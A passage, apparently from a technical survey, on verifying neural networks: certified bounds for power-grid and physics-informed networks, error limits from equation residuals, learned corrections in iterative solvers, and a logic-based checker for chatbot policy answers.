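The certified limit on line violations fell to zero on the 57-bus grid and by a factor of at least seven on the others. On the 793-bus grid, the extra penalty increased training time from about 20 to 28 hours.

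The first network's true worst case lies somewhere between 0.75, the worst found in testing, and 3,820, a loose upper limit from a verifier that ran out of time. The drop from 3,820 to 4.66 therefore doesn't mean that the network became 800 times safer. In the tests, the worst generator violations were about the same with the extra penalty as without it, and slightly higher on three of the four grids. Giraud and colleagues conclude that the network learned the set of feasible plans more precisely, but the test results suggest that much of the gain came from weights that are easier to bound. That gain still matters, because an operator can use a limit of 4.66 but not one of 3,820.

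The result also shows why a physics penalty is a poor substitute for a certified penalty. The physics penalty acts only at the training samples and does not steer training toward weights that give a verifier tight bounds. With physics penalties alone, the certified bounds were too loose to be useful.

Even the improved limits would not satisfy an operator, because a voltage 0.35 beyond its permitted range is a serious fault. Grids normally keep voltages within about a tenth of the nominal value. Giraud and colleagues point out that an operator can clamp generator settings but not voltages or line flows, which follow from the physics.

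The certificates also don't cover whether each customer gets the power requested. The voltage network's formulas calculate the loads its predicted voltages would serve, which can differ from the actual loads. On the 793-bus grid, the network with the extra penalty matched total active demand to 98.7% in testing, because errors at different buses cancelled out, but it matched individual loads to only 84.9%. Without the extra penalty, the network matched individual loads to 89.5%. Worst-case training tightened the limits that the verifier checked but worsened the match to individual loads, which was outside the specification.

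### Tests and proofs in 2026

The power grid benchmark in VNN-COMP has its equations inside the network file because the competition's specification format does not support trigonometric functions. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier checks in each instance whether the worst violation of constraints such as power balance, line limits and generator limits stays within a tolerance. Each result is therefore a yes or no for a stated tolerance, and a yes does not show that the network has no violations.

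*Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) measures the mismatch at individual buses for networks that compute the state of a grid. On a 500-bus grid, a physics-informed loss reduced the worst mismatch for two of three network designs and left the third unchanged. The third design improved by a factor of two to three when its training data included grids with altered lines. On grids absent from training, the mismatch at the worst bus was up to 45 times the average (775 against a mean of 17). These are test results, so the true worst cases may be higher.

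A network can also predict a state that satisfies every limit when the real state does not. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) sets up a search on a 14-bus grid for loads where the network predicts an acceptable value, such as a voltage above its minimum, but the solved AC equations give a value below the minimum by a chosen margin.

The alternative is to enforce the constraints in the deployed model. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes networks followed by layers that repair or complete the output so that it satisfies the constraints. As with the clipped correction, feasibility then depends on those layers instead of on the trained weights. The cost of the plan still depends on the network, so Van Hentenryck treats solution quality as a separate guarantee.

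## Physics-informed networks for differential equations: what a small equation residual proves

The power grid networks learned partly from solved examples, but a physics-informed neural network, or PINN, can learn from a differential equation alone. It takes a time and a position as input and approximates the equation's solution at that point. Training reduces the equation residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equation. Computing the residual doesn't require the true solution, so the equation can also serve as the specification.

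A small training loss doesn't prove that the solution is accurate. The residual may be large between the points sampled in training, and even if it is small everywhere, the solution can still have a large error.

### Training on Burgers' equation

Burgers' equation is a simplified model of fluid flow and a common test for PINNs. If u(t, x) is the fluid's speed at time t and position x along a line, the equation is

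u_t + u·u_x − (0.01/π)·u_xx = 0

Subscripts mark rates of change. The term u·u_x describes the fluid carrying its own speed along, and the last term describes friction smoothing out differences in speed. The standard test starts from u = −sin(πx) for x between −1 and 1 and holds u at zero at both ends. The left half flows right, the right half flows left, and a steep front forms where they meet.

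The usual network for this test has eight hidden layers of 20 neurons, or about 3,000 weights. Its derivatives come from automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to every operation in the network. The training loss adds up three averages:

- the squared residual at sampled points, called collocation points
- the squared difference from −sin(πx) at sampled points at time zero
- the squared output at sampled times at the two ends

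The equation term alone doesn't determine the solution. The function u = 0 satisfies Burgers' equation and both boundary conditions exactly, and only the initial condition rules it out.

Suppose a network has learned u = 1 − t + t²/2 as the solution to a simpler equation, u′ = −u with u(0) = 1. The residual is u′ + u = t²/2, which is 0.005 at t = 0.1 and 0.5 at t = 1. Calculating it doesn't require the true solution, e^(−t).

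In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) turn the three loss terms into a specification that requires the initial error, the boundary error and the residual to each stay within a tolerance at every point of the domain. This specification covers every input the network will receive, whereas robustness proofs for image classifiers usually cover only small neighbourhoods of test images.

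### What sampled points miss

Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, prove that residuals sampled at finitely many points cannot certify the solution at any other point. A smooth bump between the sampled points can change the solution there by any amount without changing the loss. They add that a particular network may be unable to represent a particular bump.

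*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example for the equation f(x) = 0, with the loss computed at 11 points spaced 0.1 apart from 0 to 1. A function that is zero at each point but rises to 1 within 0.001 of it, and stays at 1 in between, has a loss of zero but is wrong by 1 on almost all of the interval.

Mukherjee and colleagues' remedy is to limit how steep the network can be. If the slope never exceeds 2, a function that is zero at points 0.1 apart can't rise above 0.1 between them. For a broad class of equations, they prove that a steepness limit and one known value of the solution are enough for the network to converge to the true solution as the loss shrinks to zero on increasingly dense points.

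On easy problems, the gap between the residual measured at sample points and a guaranteed bound on it may be modest. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, trains a small network on a differential equation in one variable with 50 collocation points. The root-mean-square residual at those points is about 0.019. Splitting the domain into 10,000 pieces and bounding the residual on each one guarantees that it never exceeds 0.077, about four times the root-mean-square value. The residual is largest near the two ends of the domain.

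### How ∂-CROWN bounds a residual

Eiras and colleagues' tool, ∂-CROWN, extends the CROWN method of linear bounds from a network's output to its derivatives. It works as follows.

1. **Bound the neurons.** Ordinary bound propagation gives limits on the input to every neuron over a piece of the domain.
2. **Bound the first derivatives.** By the chain rule, the derivative at each layer is the derivative at the previous layer, multiplied by the weights and by the slope of each neuron's activation function. The limits from step 1 also limit those slopes. The tool then replaces each product with straight-line bounds.
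3. **Bound the second derivatives.** The same procedure applies, but it also needs the curvature of the activation function.
4. **Assemble the equation.** The tool combines the limits on u and its derivatives as the equation prescribes, with straight-line bounds for products such as u·u_x.
5. **Split the domain.** The tool estimates the true range of the residual by sampling. It then repeatedly splits the piece whose computed limits overshoot that estimate the most.

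This example applies step 4 to one piece of the Burgers domain, using simple intervals and invented numbers. Suppose u lies in [0.4, 0.5], u_t in [0.8, 0.9], u_x in [−2, −1.8] and u_xx in [−10, 10]. Then u·u_x lies in [−1, −0.72], and the friction term lies within ±0.032. The three ranges add up to a residual between −0.232 and 0.212, so its size is at most 0.232 everywhere on that piece.

### Four small networks and weeks of computing

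Eiras and colleagues applied ∂-CROWN to networks for four equations. Burgers' equation and the Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics are standard tests. The Allen–Cahn equation describes how the components of an alloy separate. The diffusion–sorption equation describes a pollutant spreading through groundwater while some of it sticks to the soil. The table gives the largest squared residual.

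| Equation | Hidden layers × neurons | Worst of 10,000 samples | Worst of 1 million samples | Certified limit | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 8 × 20 | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 280,000 s (3 days) |
| Schrödinger | 5 × 100 | 0.00073 | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 1,200,000 s (14 days) |
| Allen–Cahn | 6 × 40 | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 670,000 s (8 days) |
| Diffusion–sorption | 7 × 40 | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 2,400,000 s (28 days) |

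The pretrained diffusion–sorption network came from a public benchmark. It appeared to satisfy its equation closely when checked at 10,000 random points, but a check at a million points showed that it did not. Since the smaller sample missed the problem, the region with larger residuals probably covers less than about 0.03% of the domain. One likely location is the corner where a starting concentration of 0 meets a boundary held at 1, because the true solution jumps there.

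Checked against a conventional solver, this network had a largest error of 0.99 on a solution that ranges from 0 to 1. The Allen–Cahn network's largest error was 0.86 on a solution that ranges from −1 to 1, although its average error was only 0.0079. The networks for Burgers' and Schrödinger's equations, which had much smaller residuals, had largest errors of 0.004 and 0.00007. The two inaccurate networks could therefore be identified by their larger residuals, though residuals from different equations are not on a common scale.

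The proofs added less than the table might suggest, because the million samples had already exposed both poor networks. Eiras and colleagues report that drawing a million samples takes 0.21 seconds for a Burgers network. The proofs do rule out much worse values between the samples, though for Burgers' equation the true worst case could still be anywhere from 0.018 to 0.103.

The time needed to certify a single network is hard to justify. Certifying the Burgers network on a laptop took about 350 times as long as training it, which took 13 minutes. For the diffusion–sorption equation, a conventional solver needs about 60 seconds per point and the network needs 0.003 seconds. The certificate took as long as 40,000 runs of that solver, so it would save time only if people used the network more often than that.

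### Why derivatives loosen the limits

The starting and boundary conditions took much less time to certify than the residual, most of them under ten minutes, because they mainly concern the network's output. The residual depends on derivatives, and each derivative adds another chain of multiplications that the verifier has to bound. Eiras and colleagues compare this to making the network deeper, which is known to loosen bounds.

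For example, the derivative of a network with one neuron in each of eight layers is a product that includes eight slopes. If the verifier can bound each slope only to within 10%, the product could be anywhere from 0.43 to 2.14 times its nominal value. A second derivative adds more products.

The activation function adds to the difficulty. A relu network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and it can't represent the friction term in Burgers' equation, which contains a second derivative. PINNs therefore use smooth functions such as tanh. Splitting tightens the bounds on these functions but never makes them exact, as with the products in the quadrotor's equations.

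After 10,000 seconds, ∂-CROWN had certified only that the squared residual for Burgers' equation was at most 13. In the same time, a general-purpose version of linear bounds gave a bound of 178, and plain intervals gave 2,780. Lowering the bound from 13 to 0.103 took three more days and brought the total to two million splits.

Eiras and colleagues also tried adversarial training, retraining the Burgers network at points moved towards larger residuals. This lowered the certified limit from 0.103 to 0.024 and the sampled maximum from 0.018 to 0.0036. They could not get the method to train stably on Schrödinger's equation.

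### The same residual with very different errors

Even a perfect certificate bounds only the residual, and Eiras and colleagues give no guarantee about the error in the solution. They found that the residual and the solution error fell together during training on Burgers' equation, but the relationship between them depends on the equation.

The equations u′ = −10u and u′ = 10u, with u(0) = 0, both have the solution u = 0. If a network's output also starts at 0 and has a constant residual of 0.001, its error for the first equation never exceeds 0.0001, because earlier errors decay. For the second equation, earlier errors grow, and the total error is 0.0001·(e^(10t) − 1). At t = 1 this is 2.2, about 22,000 times the error for the first equation with the same residual.

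Hillebrecht and Unger (2022), in *Certified machine learning*, turn this into a general limit for linear equations that evolve over time. If g is the rate at which the equation can amplify a disturbance and R(s) limits the residual at time s, then

error at time t ≤ M·e^(gt)·(starting error) + ∫₀ᵗ M·e^(g(t−s))·R(s) ds

where M is a constant that depends on the equation. The limit doesn't depend on how anyone trained the network, so it also applies outside the training range. In one test, they trained a network for an advection equation up to time 4 and evaluated it up to time 8. Both the error and the overestimate grew, but the limit still held.

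The formula needs reliable values for g and M. Hillebrecht and Unger estimated M from random inputs in an example from quantum field theory. This shows that M is at least 164, but a guarantee needs an upper limit. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, their error estimate was about a hundred times the actual error, and it was not guaranteed because the network conserved volume only approximately.

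Liu, Huang and Protopapas (2023), in *Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, derive similar error bounds for other equations, including many ordinary differential equations, but they take the largest residual from a fine grid. To turn these bounds into proofs, a tool such as ∂-CROWN would have to bound the residual across the whole domain.

### A theorem that limits the error

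Lyapunov functions, which were used to prove that the quadrotor returns to hover, can also be found by solving a differential equation. In *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026), Jun Liu of the University of Waterloo proves a simple limit on the error in a physics-informed network's solution to that equation.

Take a system x′ = f(x) that settles to rest at x = 0, and choose a cost rate ω(x) that is zero at rest and positive elsewhere. Let V(x) be the total cost that builds up along the path starting at x. Then V satisfies

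V′(x)·f(x) = −ω(x), with V(0) = 0

Suppose a network supplies an approximation W of V, with W(0) = 0 and residual r(x) = W′(x)·f(x) + ω(x). By the theorem, if ε < 1 and |r(x)| ≤ ε·ω(x) everywhere in a region that no path leaves, then |W(x) − V(x)| ≤ ε·V(x) throughout that region.

The proof follows W along one path:

1. By the definition of r, W changes along the path at the rate −ω + r.
2. Over unlimited time the path reaches rest, where W is zero. So W changes by −W(x) in total.
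3. Adding up the rates gives −W(x) = −(total of ω) + (total of r). The total of ω is V(x), so V(x) − W(x) is the total of r along the path.
4. Since |r| never exceeds ε·ω, the size of that total is at most ε times the total of ω, which is ε·V(x).

For x′ = −x and ω = x², the true solution is V = x²/2, since x·(−x) = −x². If the network learns W = 0.55x², its residual is 1.1x·(−x) + x² = −0.1x², so ε = 0.1. The theorem allows an error of up to 10% of V, and the actual error is 0.05x², exactly 10%.

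Proving stability requires only an upper bound on r. If r ≤ ε·ω, W is still a valid Lyapunov function, however negative r becomes. In the same example, 5x² is ten times the true solution, but it still decreases along every path.

As with the quadrotor, the condition is hardest to check near the resting point. Liu adjusts W so that its value and slope are exactly zero there. Within a distance of 0.1 of that point, the verifier α,β-CROWN checks a bound on the second derivatives of r that implies the condition. Farther out, it checks the condition directly.

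For a pendulum held upright by a controller, a network with one hidden layer of 400 neurons had a certified ε of 0.000033, and certification took two minutes on one graphics processor. Liu proves a similar theorem for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution is the lowest cost that any controller can achieve from each state. The certified ε for that equation was 0.00022, which guarantees that the cost of the controller derived from the network is at most 0.044% above the lowest possible.

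These proofs were far quicker than ∂-CROWN's, but the tasks differ. Liu's equations involve only first derivatives, the networks have a single hidden layer, and the pendulum has only two state variables. Liu expects higher dimensions to remain difficult.

### When a small residual proves nothing

Liu's condition compares r with ω, and a fixed bound on r would not be enough. In Liu's counterexample, x′ = −x again, and the residual is r(x) = δ·log 2/|log|x|| for x between −1/2 and 1/2. It never exceeds δ, which can be arbitrarily small. But the path approaches zero without ever reaching it, and r shrinks so slowly along the path that its integral over time is infinite, so Step 4 of the proof gives no bound.

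No smooth W with W(0) = 0 has exactly that residual, so the example shows that the argument fails but doesn't give a wrong solution. A small change to the residual gives one. Let r be 0.01 wherever |x| is more than a millionth, and let it fall smoothly to zero within that distance. A path from x = 0.5 takes about 13 units of time to get that close, and the error grows by 0.01 per unit. The total error is 0.136, which is more than the true V(0.5) of 0.125. W(0.5) is therefore negative, so W isn't a valid Lyapunov function, although its residual never exceeds 0.01.

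PINN training usually minimises the mean squared residual, but a small average residual does not guarantee a small error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L^2 Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, prove that for some Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations with eight or more state variables, there are functions that meet the end condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small mean squared residual, yet are arbitrarily far from the solution.

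A network's mean squared residual can be small even if its residual is large in a small region, especially in high dimensions. In eight dimensions, a region one tenth as wide as the domain in every direction takes up one hundred-millionth of the volume. A residual of 100 confined to that region adds only 0.0001 to the mean squared residual.

If the loss instead penalises the largest residual, Wang and colleagues prove for a class of these equations that a small loss does imply a small error. In practice they approximated this with adversarial training, and they tested it on control problems with known solutions:

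| Training method | Average error, 100 variables | Average error, 250 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared residual | 3.47% | 6.74% |
| Adversarial training | 0.27% | 0.95% |

The theorem shows that a small loss allows an arbitrarily large error, but the 3.47% error suggests that training doesn't usually produce one. Adversarial training searches for large residuals but can't prove that it has found the largest. Proving a bound by splitting the domain isn't realistic with 100 variables, since halving each one once gives about 10³⁰ pieces.

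Training can also go wrong on much simpler equations. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which PINNs failed on convection, reaction and wave (Helmholtz) equations. The researchers attributed the first two failures to a loss that is hard to minimise and the third to an imbalance between the equation and boundary terms. Changing the weights of the terms can help. The total loss doesn't show which condition the network satisfies poorly, but the three separate tolerances in Eiras and colleagues' specification do.

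### A fusion reactor network and a standard verifier

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Controlling one requires quickly solving the Grad–Shafranov equation, which describes the balance between the plasma's pressure and those fields. In *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, Rizqa, Hole and Gretton (2025) trained PINNs to solve it and checked one with Marabou, the verifier used for the satellite detector.

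One study used the verifier Marabou to check a network's output, but not its equation residual. The output is the magnetic flux, which should be most extreme at the magnetic axis, a single point at the centre of the plasma. Marabou searched for any point outside a small box around the expected axis that had a more extreme flux. It found none for plasma shapes with an elongation (height relative to width) between 1 and 3, the range used in training. The reported times add up to about two minutes. For elongations between 4 and 4.5, outside the training range, Marabou found counterexamples, and the network's predictions did not fit the true plasma boundary.

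This physical check is useful and takes much less computation than bounding derivatives, but it is weaker than the word "verified" suggests. Rizqa and colleagues set the flux thresholds by fitting straight lines to the network's own predictions, so the proof shows that the network is consistent with itself. A network with the wrong flux everywhere could pass if its extreme point were in the right place. They also held the other shape parameters fixed, and because Marabou uses 32-bit arithmetic, they had to allow a tolerance of 0.001 in some queries.

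Running time depended heavily on the form of the query. Searching the whole width of the plasma for a point with a given flux took 17,642 seconds, while searching it in eight slices took 2,678 seconds.

Their tests on a related network are also relevant to the claim that physics helps on unfamiliar inputs. The average error for unseen plasma shapes was 1.7% when the triangularity, a measure of how D-shaped the plasma is, stayed within the training range, and 8.4% when it did not. The largest error rose from 7.2% to 19%. A second type of network, trained with the same physics loss, did no better. For both networks, training had applied the equation only to shapes within the range.

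### Certifying the solution instead of the residual

Newer methods try to enclose the true solution directly. In *Learn and Verify*, Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) train one network to approximate the solution of an ordinary differential equation and two more to bound it from below and above. For u′ = f(t, u), the lower bound must start at or below the true initial value and satisfy u′ ≤ f(t, u) at all times. The upper bound must satisfy the reverse inequalities. The true solution then lies between them.

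For u′ = −u with u(0) = 1 and t ≥ 0, the function 1 − t is a lower bound on the solution because its residual, −t, is never positive. The earlier approximation, 1 − t + t²/2, is an upper bound because its residual, t²/2, is never negative. At t = 0.5 the bounds are 0.5 and 0.625, and the true value is 0.607. Here the signs of the residuals are enough to bound the solution, without any estimate of how errors grow.

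Tanaka and Yatabe check the inequalities with interval arithmetic, splitting any stretch of time where the check fails into shorter ones. The computer rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so rounding errors can't invalidate the proof. The method works however the floor and ceiling were produced, but so far it covers only ordinary differential equations, where the solution depends on time alone.

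*TorchLean* (2026) reduces the amount of software that people must trust by stating the final step of a residual certificate as a theorem in the proof assistant Lean. As in the Burgers example, interval arithmetic uses sound bounds on u and its derivatives to bound the residual, and the result applies only to the residual.

Anwer and colleagues convert the network's output into a finite-element solution and certify that instead of the raw network. This standard engineering format stores values at the nodes of a mesh and interpolates between them, so the solution cannot have a bump between nodes. Conventional numerical analysis then bounds the error at chosen points in two parts, the distance from the converted solution to the best answer the mesh allows and the distance from that answer to the true solution. The second part still needs theory for each type of equation, and Anwer and colleagues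 make it fully computable only for a class of one-dimensional problems.

They claim no advantage over a conventional solver for a single linear problem, because correcting the network's answer exactly reproduces the conventional solution. They argue instead for reusing the network across many loads, shapes or material properties, where an approximate correction with a guaranteed error may be enough.

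## Learned proposals checked by exact computation: equation solvers and policy checkers

Anwer and colleagues concede that an exact correction of a network's answer gives the same solution as a conventional solver. The network can still be useful if it helps a conventional solver reach that solution sooner. Because the network only proposes answers and an exact calculation tests them, users can trust the result without a proof about the network's weights. This works well for equation solvers, where the problem is a known matrix. Amazon sells a policy checker with a similar design, but a language model also writes the statement that the exact calculation tests, so a correct proof can be about the wrong statement.

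### One fast component and one slow one

Simulations of heat, stress or fluid flow usually require solving a large system of linear equations, Ax = b. The simulation supplies the matrix A and the vector b, and x holds the unknown values at the points of a grid. Multiplying any proposed x by A and subtracting the result from b gives the residual, b − Ax. If the system has a single solution, the residual is zero only at that solution. A computer can check every equation in the system because there are finitely many, whereas a physics-informed network has to satisfy its equation at infinitely many points.

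Iterative solvers use the residual to improve a guess. The simplest rule adds the residual to the guess, x ← x + (b − Ax). Take

A = diag(1, 0.01), b = (1, 0.01)

where diag lists the numbers on the diagonal and every other entry is zero. The solution is (1, 1). Starting from (0, 0), the first step gives (1, 0.01). The first component is now exact, but the second closes only 1% of its remaining distance per step and needs 459 steps to come within 0.01 of the answer.

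Real grids behave similarly. Classical iterations quickly remove errors that jump from one grid point to the next but are slow to remove errors that vary smoothly across the whole grid. Neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns first, so the two complement each other. The network can supply a better starting guess, called a warm start, or corrections while the solver runs.

### A learned correction that vanishes at the solution

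Hsieh, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Neural PDE Solvers with Convergence Guarantees*, designed a correction that cannot move the solution. Let Ψ(x) be one step of a classical solver and w = Ψ(x) − x the change it makes. Leaving out the handling of boundary values, their new step is

Φ(x) = Ψ(x) + Hw

where H is a network with no nonlinear functions and no constant terms, so it turns zero into zero. At the solution the classical step changes nothing, so w = 0, Hw = 0 and the new step changes nothing either. This holds for any weights.

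It doesn't show that the iteration reaches the solution. In the example, if H multiplies the second component of w by a learned number h, each step multiplies the error in that component by 1 − 0.01(1 + h).

| h | Error multiplied by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | The classical solver |
| 49 | 0.5 | Seven steps to come within 0.01 |
| 99 | 0 | Exact after one step |
| 250 | −1.51 | Diverges |
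| −1 | 1 | Never moves |

The vector b does not appear in the multiplier. Hsieh and colleagues prove more generally that if the iteration converges from every starting point for one choice of sources and boundary values, it converges for every choice on the same grid. They have no such proof for a new shape or grid size, but they write that if the network fails there, the iteration doesn't converge and there is no risk of an incorrect result.

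The last row of the table shows why the stopping rule matters to that claim. A network that exactly cancels the classical step leaves every x unchanged. A program that stops when x stops changing would then return its starting guess, while one that stops only when the residual is small would keep running.

The method generalised in tests. Hsieh and colleagues trained one version on a single 64 × 64 square without heat sources, then ran it on 256 × 256 grids that included an L-shape, a domain with cylinders and a square with sources. It converged in every setting and took about half as much arithmetic as a comparable multigrid solver, a classical method that reduces smooth errors faster by working on coarser copies of the grid. It also matched or beat the fastest solver they found in FEniCS, a widely used package, although they stopped both once the error had fallen to 1% of its initial size.

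### HINTS: a network every 25th step

*A Hybrid Iterative Numerical Transferable Solver (HINTS) for PDEs* (Zhang, Kahana and colleagues, 2022) uses a nonlinear network for some of the steps. Most steps use the Jacobi method, a classical rule much like the one above. At regular intervals, the solver instead passes the current residual to a DeepONet, a network that maps one function to another, and adds the network's output to x. The solver stops when the residual falls below a threshold.

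They compared three set-ups on two one-dimensional equations, using a grid of 30 intervals for each. The Poisson equation describes steady heat flow, among other things, and the Helmholtz equation describes waves.

| Method | Poisson | Helmholtz |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobi alone | Error about 10⁻² after 400 steps | Diverges |
| Jacobi with a warm start from the network | Error about 10⁻⁴ after 400 steps | Diverges |
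| HINTS | Error about 10⁻¹⁶ after 200 steps | Same precision after about 300 steps |

For the Poisson equation, the network reduced the error in the seven smoothest patterns. From the eighth on, it failed to reduce the error and added new errors to the smooth patterns. The Jacobi steps therefore have to shrink the rough errors before the network runs again. If the network runs too often, there are too few Jacobi steps in between to do this, and if it runs too rarely, the smooth errors shrink slowly because Jacobi has to remove them. Using the network for about one step in twelve worked best.

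In the Helmholtz case, Jacobi alone diverges, so the solver depends on the network to converge at all, and no theorem in the paper guarantees that it will. If the network fails on an unfamiliar wave problem, the user can't fall back on Jacobi and needs a different method.

Zhang and colleagues report run times up to about a hundred times shorter than the corresponding classical methods on the one-dimensional Poisson equation. This speedup is weak evidence of practical savings, because Jacobi is among the slowest solvers in use and a one-dimensional problem of this kind can be solved directly in a single pass through the grid. More usefully, HINTS also converged on a three-dimensional Helmholtz problem and on an L-shaped domain whose triangular mesh differed from the uniform grid that the network takes as input.

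### When the steps shrink and the residual does not

HINTS can stall while its residual is still large. Wu, van Beek and colleagues (2026), in *Are Deep Learning Based Hybrid PDE Solvers Reliable?*, trained a HINTS network on a coarse grid and ran it on a one-dimensional diffusion problem with a grid size of 801. The change per cycle dropped to about 10⁻⁴ while the residual stayed near 10, which they call a false fixed point. On a fine grid the classical steps barely reduce smooth errors, and the network had been trained only on residuals from the start of a run, so it returned almost no correction for the residuals that remained later.

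HINTS tests the residual before it stops, so a stalled run wastes time but doesn't return a wrong answer as the solution. A solver that tested only the size of the change between iterations would accept that answer.

Their remedy also relies on the residual. It mixes about ten recent iterates, using weights that add up to 1. Since the equations are linear, the residual of the mixture is the same mixture of the residuals. If two iterates have residuals 3 and −1, weights of ¼ and ¾ give a residual of zero. Anderson acceleration, the standard version of this technique, picks the weights that minimize the change between iterates, and on a Helmholtz problem it stalled at about 10⁻². With weights that minimize the residual, the same solver reached 10⁻¹⁰. Training the network on whole sequences of solver steps, the more obvious remedy, took 10.9 times as long and sped up convergence by a factor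 of less than 1.2.

Meng, Zhao and Heinlein (2026), in *An overview of machine learning-enhanced iterative methods*, find the same pattern more widely: nonlinear learned corrections often cut the residual fast at first and then stagnate, or even let it grow. They also describe designs that avoid the problem by construction. Conjugate gradients, the standard solver for symmetric systems with positive eigenvalues, can use a preconditioner, a matrix that reshapes the residual before each step. That matrix must itself be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. One group has its network output a matrix G and uses

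GGᵀ + εI, with ε > 0

For any nonzero vector v, vᵀ(GGᵀ + εI)v = |Gᵀv|² + ε|v|², which is positive for any G. As with the clipped correction, the guarantee holds even if the network performs badly, which can only make the solver slower.

### Warm starts and tolerances

A warm start, in which a network supplies the initial guess, interferes least with the classical solver because the network runs only once, before the solver begins. Eshaghi, Anitescu and colleagues (2025) report in *NOWS* that this cuts iterations by a factor of two to ten and running time by 25–90% over a range of equations. One test used 2,000 unseen Poisson problems on each of several grids, from 64 × 64 to 512 × 512. The times include running the network but not training it, so the method saves time overall only for someone who solves many similar problems. If the network makes a poor guess on an unfamiliar problem, conjugate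 gradients still converges to the same solution but takes longer.

The saving also depends on how accurate the answer has to be. In the two-component example, a network that starts the slow component at 0.9 instead of 0 saves 229 steps. That is half of the 459 otherwise needed for an error of 0.01, but a sixth of the 1,375 otherwise needed for an error of one millionth. *The norm, not the labels* (2026) gives the corresponding bound for conjugate gradients and concludes that reported speed-ups can be compared only if each is given with its tolerance, stopping test and preconditioner.

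Nonlinear equations are harder because a bad starting guess can prevent convergence. Newton's method, the usual choice, repeatedly replaces the curve with its tangent and moves to where the tangent crosses zero. Applied to arctan x = 0, it goes from 1 to −0.57 to 0.12 and on towards the solution at 0. From 1.5 it goes to −1.69, 2.32 and −5.11, and keeps moving further from the solution. *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers* (2026) questions the common assumption that a network with a low test error will give a close enough starting guess. Its unmodified network failed over part of the range of loads. A regularised version converged over the whole range and was up to 5.4 times faster than raising the load in small increments, on a problem with 6.4 million unknowns.

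### What a small residual still allows

Suppose A is diag(1, 0.01) again and the proposal is (1, 0). Its residual is (0, 0.01), about 1% of the size of b, so a solver with a 1% tolerance accepts it. But the second component is 0 and should be 1. The same problem can occur without the network, since the classical rule started from (0, 0) would also stop after one step, at (1, 0.01).

For this matrix, the error can be as large as the residual divided by the smallest number on the diagonal, or 100 times the residual. Guaranteeing an error below 0.001 therefore requires a residual below 0.00001. For a general symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues, the divisor is the smallest eigenvalue, which standard numerical methods can estimate without involving the network. Even the exact solution of Ax = b only approximates the solution of the original differential equation, and the grid limits its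 accuracy.

Even so, the check takes far less time than the days or weeks that Eiras and colleagues needed to certify one physics-informed network. But it covers only one answer at a time, and nobody knows before a run how long it will take, which matters if the answer has a deadline.

### Translating a policy into logic

An airline's chatbot that promises a refund to the wrong passenger has no matrix to be checked against. The airline has only a policy written in English. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe a system that translates such policies into logic. In a later version of the paper, An, Bayless and colleagues present it as Automated Reasoning checks, a public service from Amazon Web Services. It works in two stages:

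1. **Before use**, a language model turns the policy document into a policy model, a list of variables and logical rules. People can inspect, test and correct the rules.
2. **For each answer**, three language model calls separately translate the question and answer into premises and a claim. A solver for logic and arithmetic compares the translations. By default, the check goes ahead only if all three agree in meaning.

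The solver then searches for a case in which the rules and premises hold but the claim is false. If none exists, the verdict is "valid". If the claim holds in some cases and fails in others, the verdict is "satisfiable", and the user gets an example of each.

The worked example is a park with a $50 entry fee, reduced to $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, or 25% if they pay partly with credits, and any discount adds a $10 fee. Credits cost 60 cents per dollar of value, come in multiples of five and can cover up to half the price. A 10% tax applies to the "final expense". The chatbot says that $35.40 is not enough for a senior visiting in the low season, and two Claude models agreed, but the solver found a way to pay with credits that costs less. Without credits, the visit costs (22.50 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75. With credits, the price before tax is $38.125, and the visitor can cover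 $15 of it with credits that cost $9, so the total is (9 + 23.125) × 1.1 = $35.34.

The arithmetic is exact, but the verdict depends on what "final expense" means. If it means the fee instead of the money spent, the tax on the credit route is $3.81, the total is $35.94, and the chatbot was right after all.

### Wrong approvals and missed approvals

An and colleagues built their test from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, with answers that often hold only under certain conditions. They made faulty versions of the answers by removing conditions, reversing conclusions or merging contradictory ones. The test had 563 examples, 377 of them correct. They ran each example three times, for 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the policy models beforehand.

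| Method | Wrong answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers not approved (of 1,131) | Wrong share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations must agree | 10 (1.8%) | 962 (85%) | 5.6% |
| One translation | 27 (4.8%) | 814 (72%) | 7.8% |
| Language model as judge, three unanimous votes | 30 (5.4%) | 765 (68%) | 7.6% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares sampled answers | 118 (21%) | 155 (14%) | 10.8% |
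| LINC, an earlier system that translates and proves | 1 (0.2%) | 1,056 (93%) | 1.3% |

Amazon's headline figure is a soundness above 99%, where soundness is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals. Ten wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions gives 99.4%. A checker that approved nothing would score 100%, and one that approved everything would score 67%. An and colleagues acknowledge that abstaining raises the score, so they also report recall. They defend the trade-off on the grounds that an unapproved answer can be revised or sent to a human agent. The last column is more relevant to someone who has received an approval, and it shows that about one approval in eighteen was wrong.

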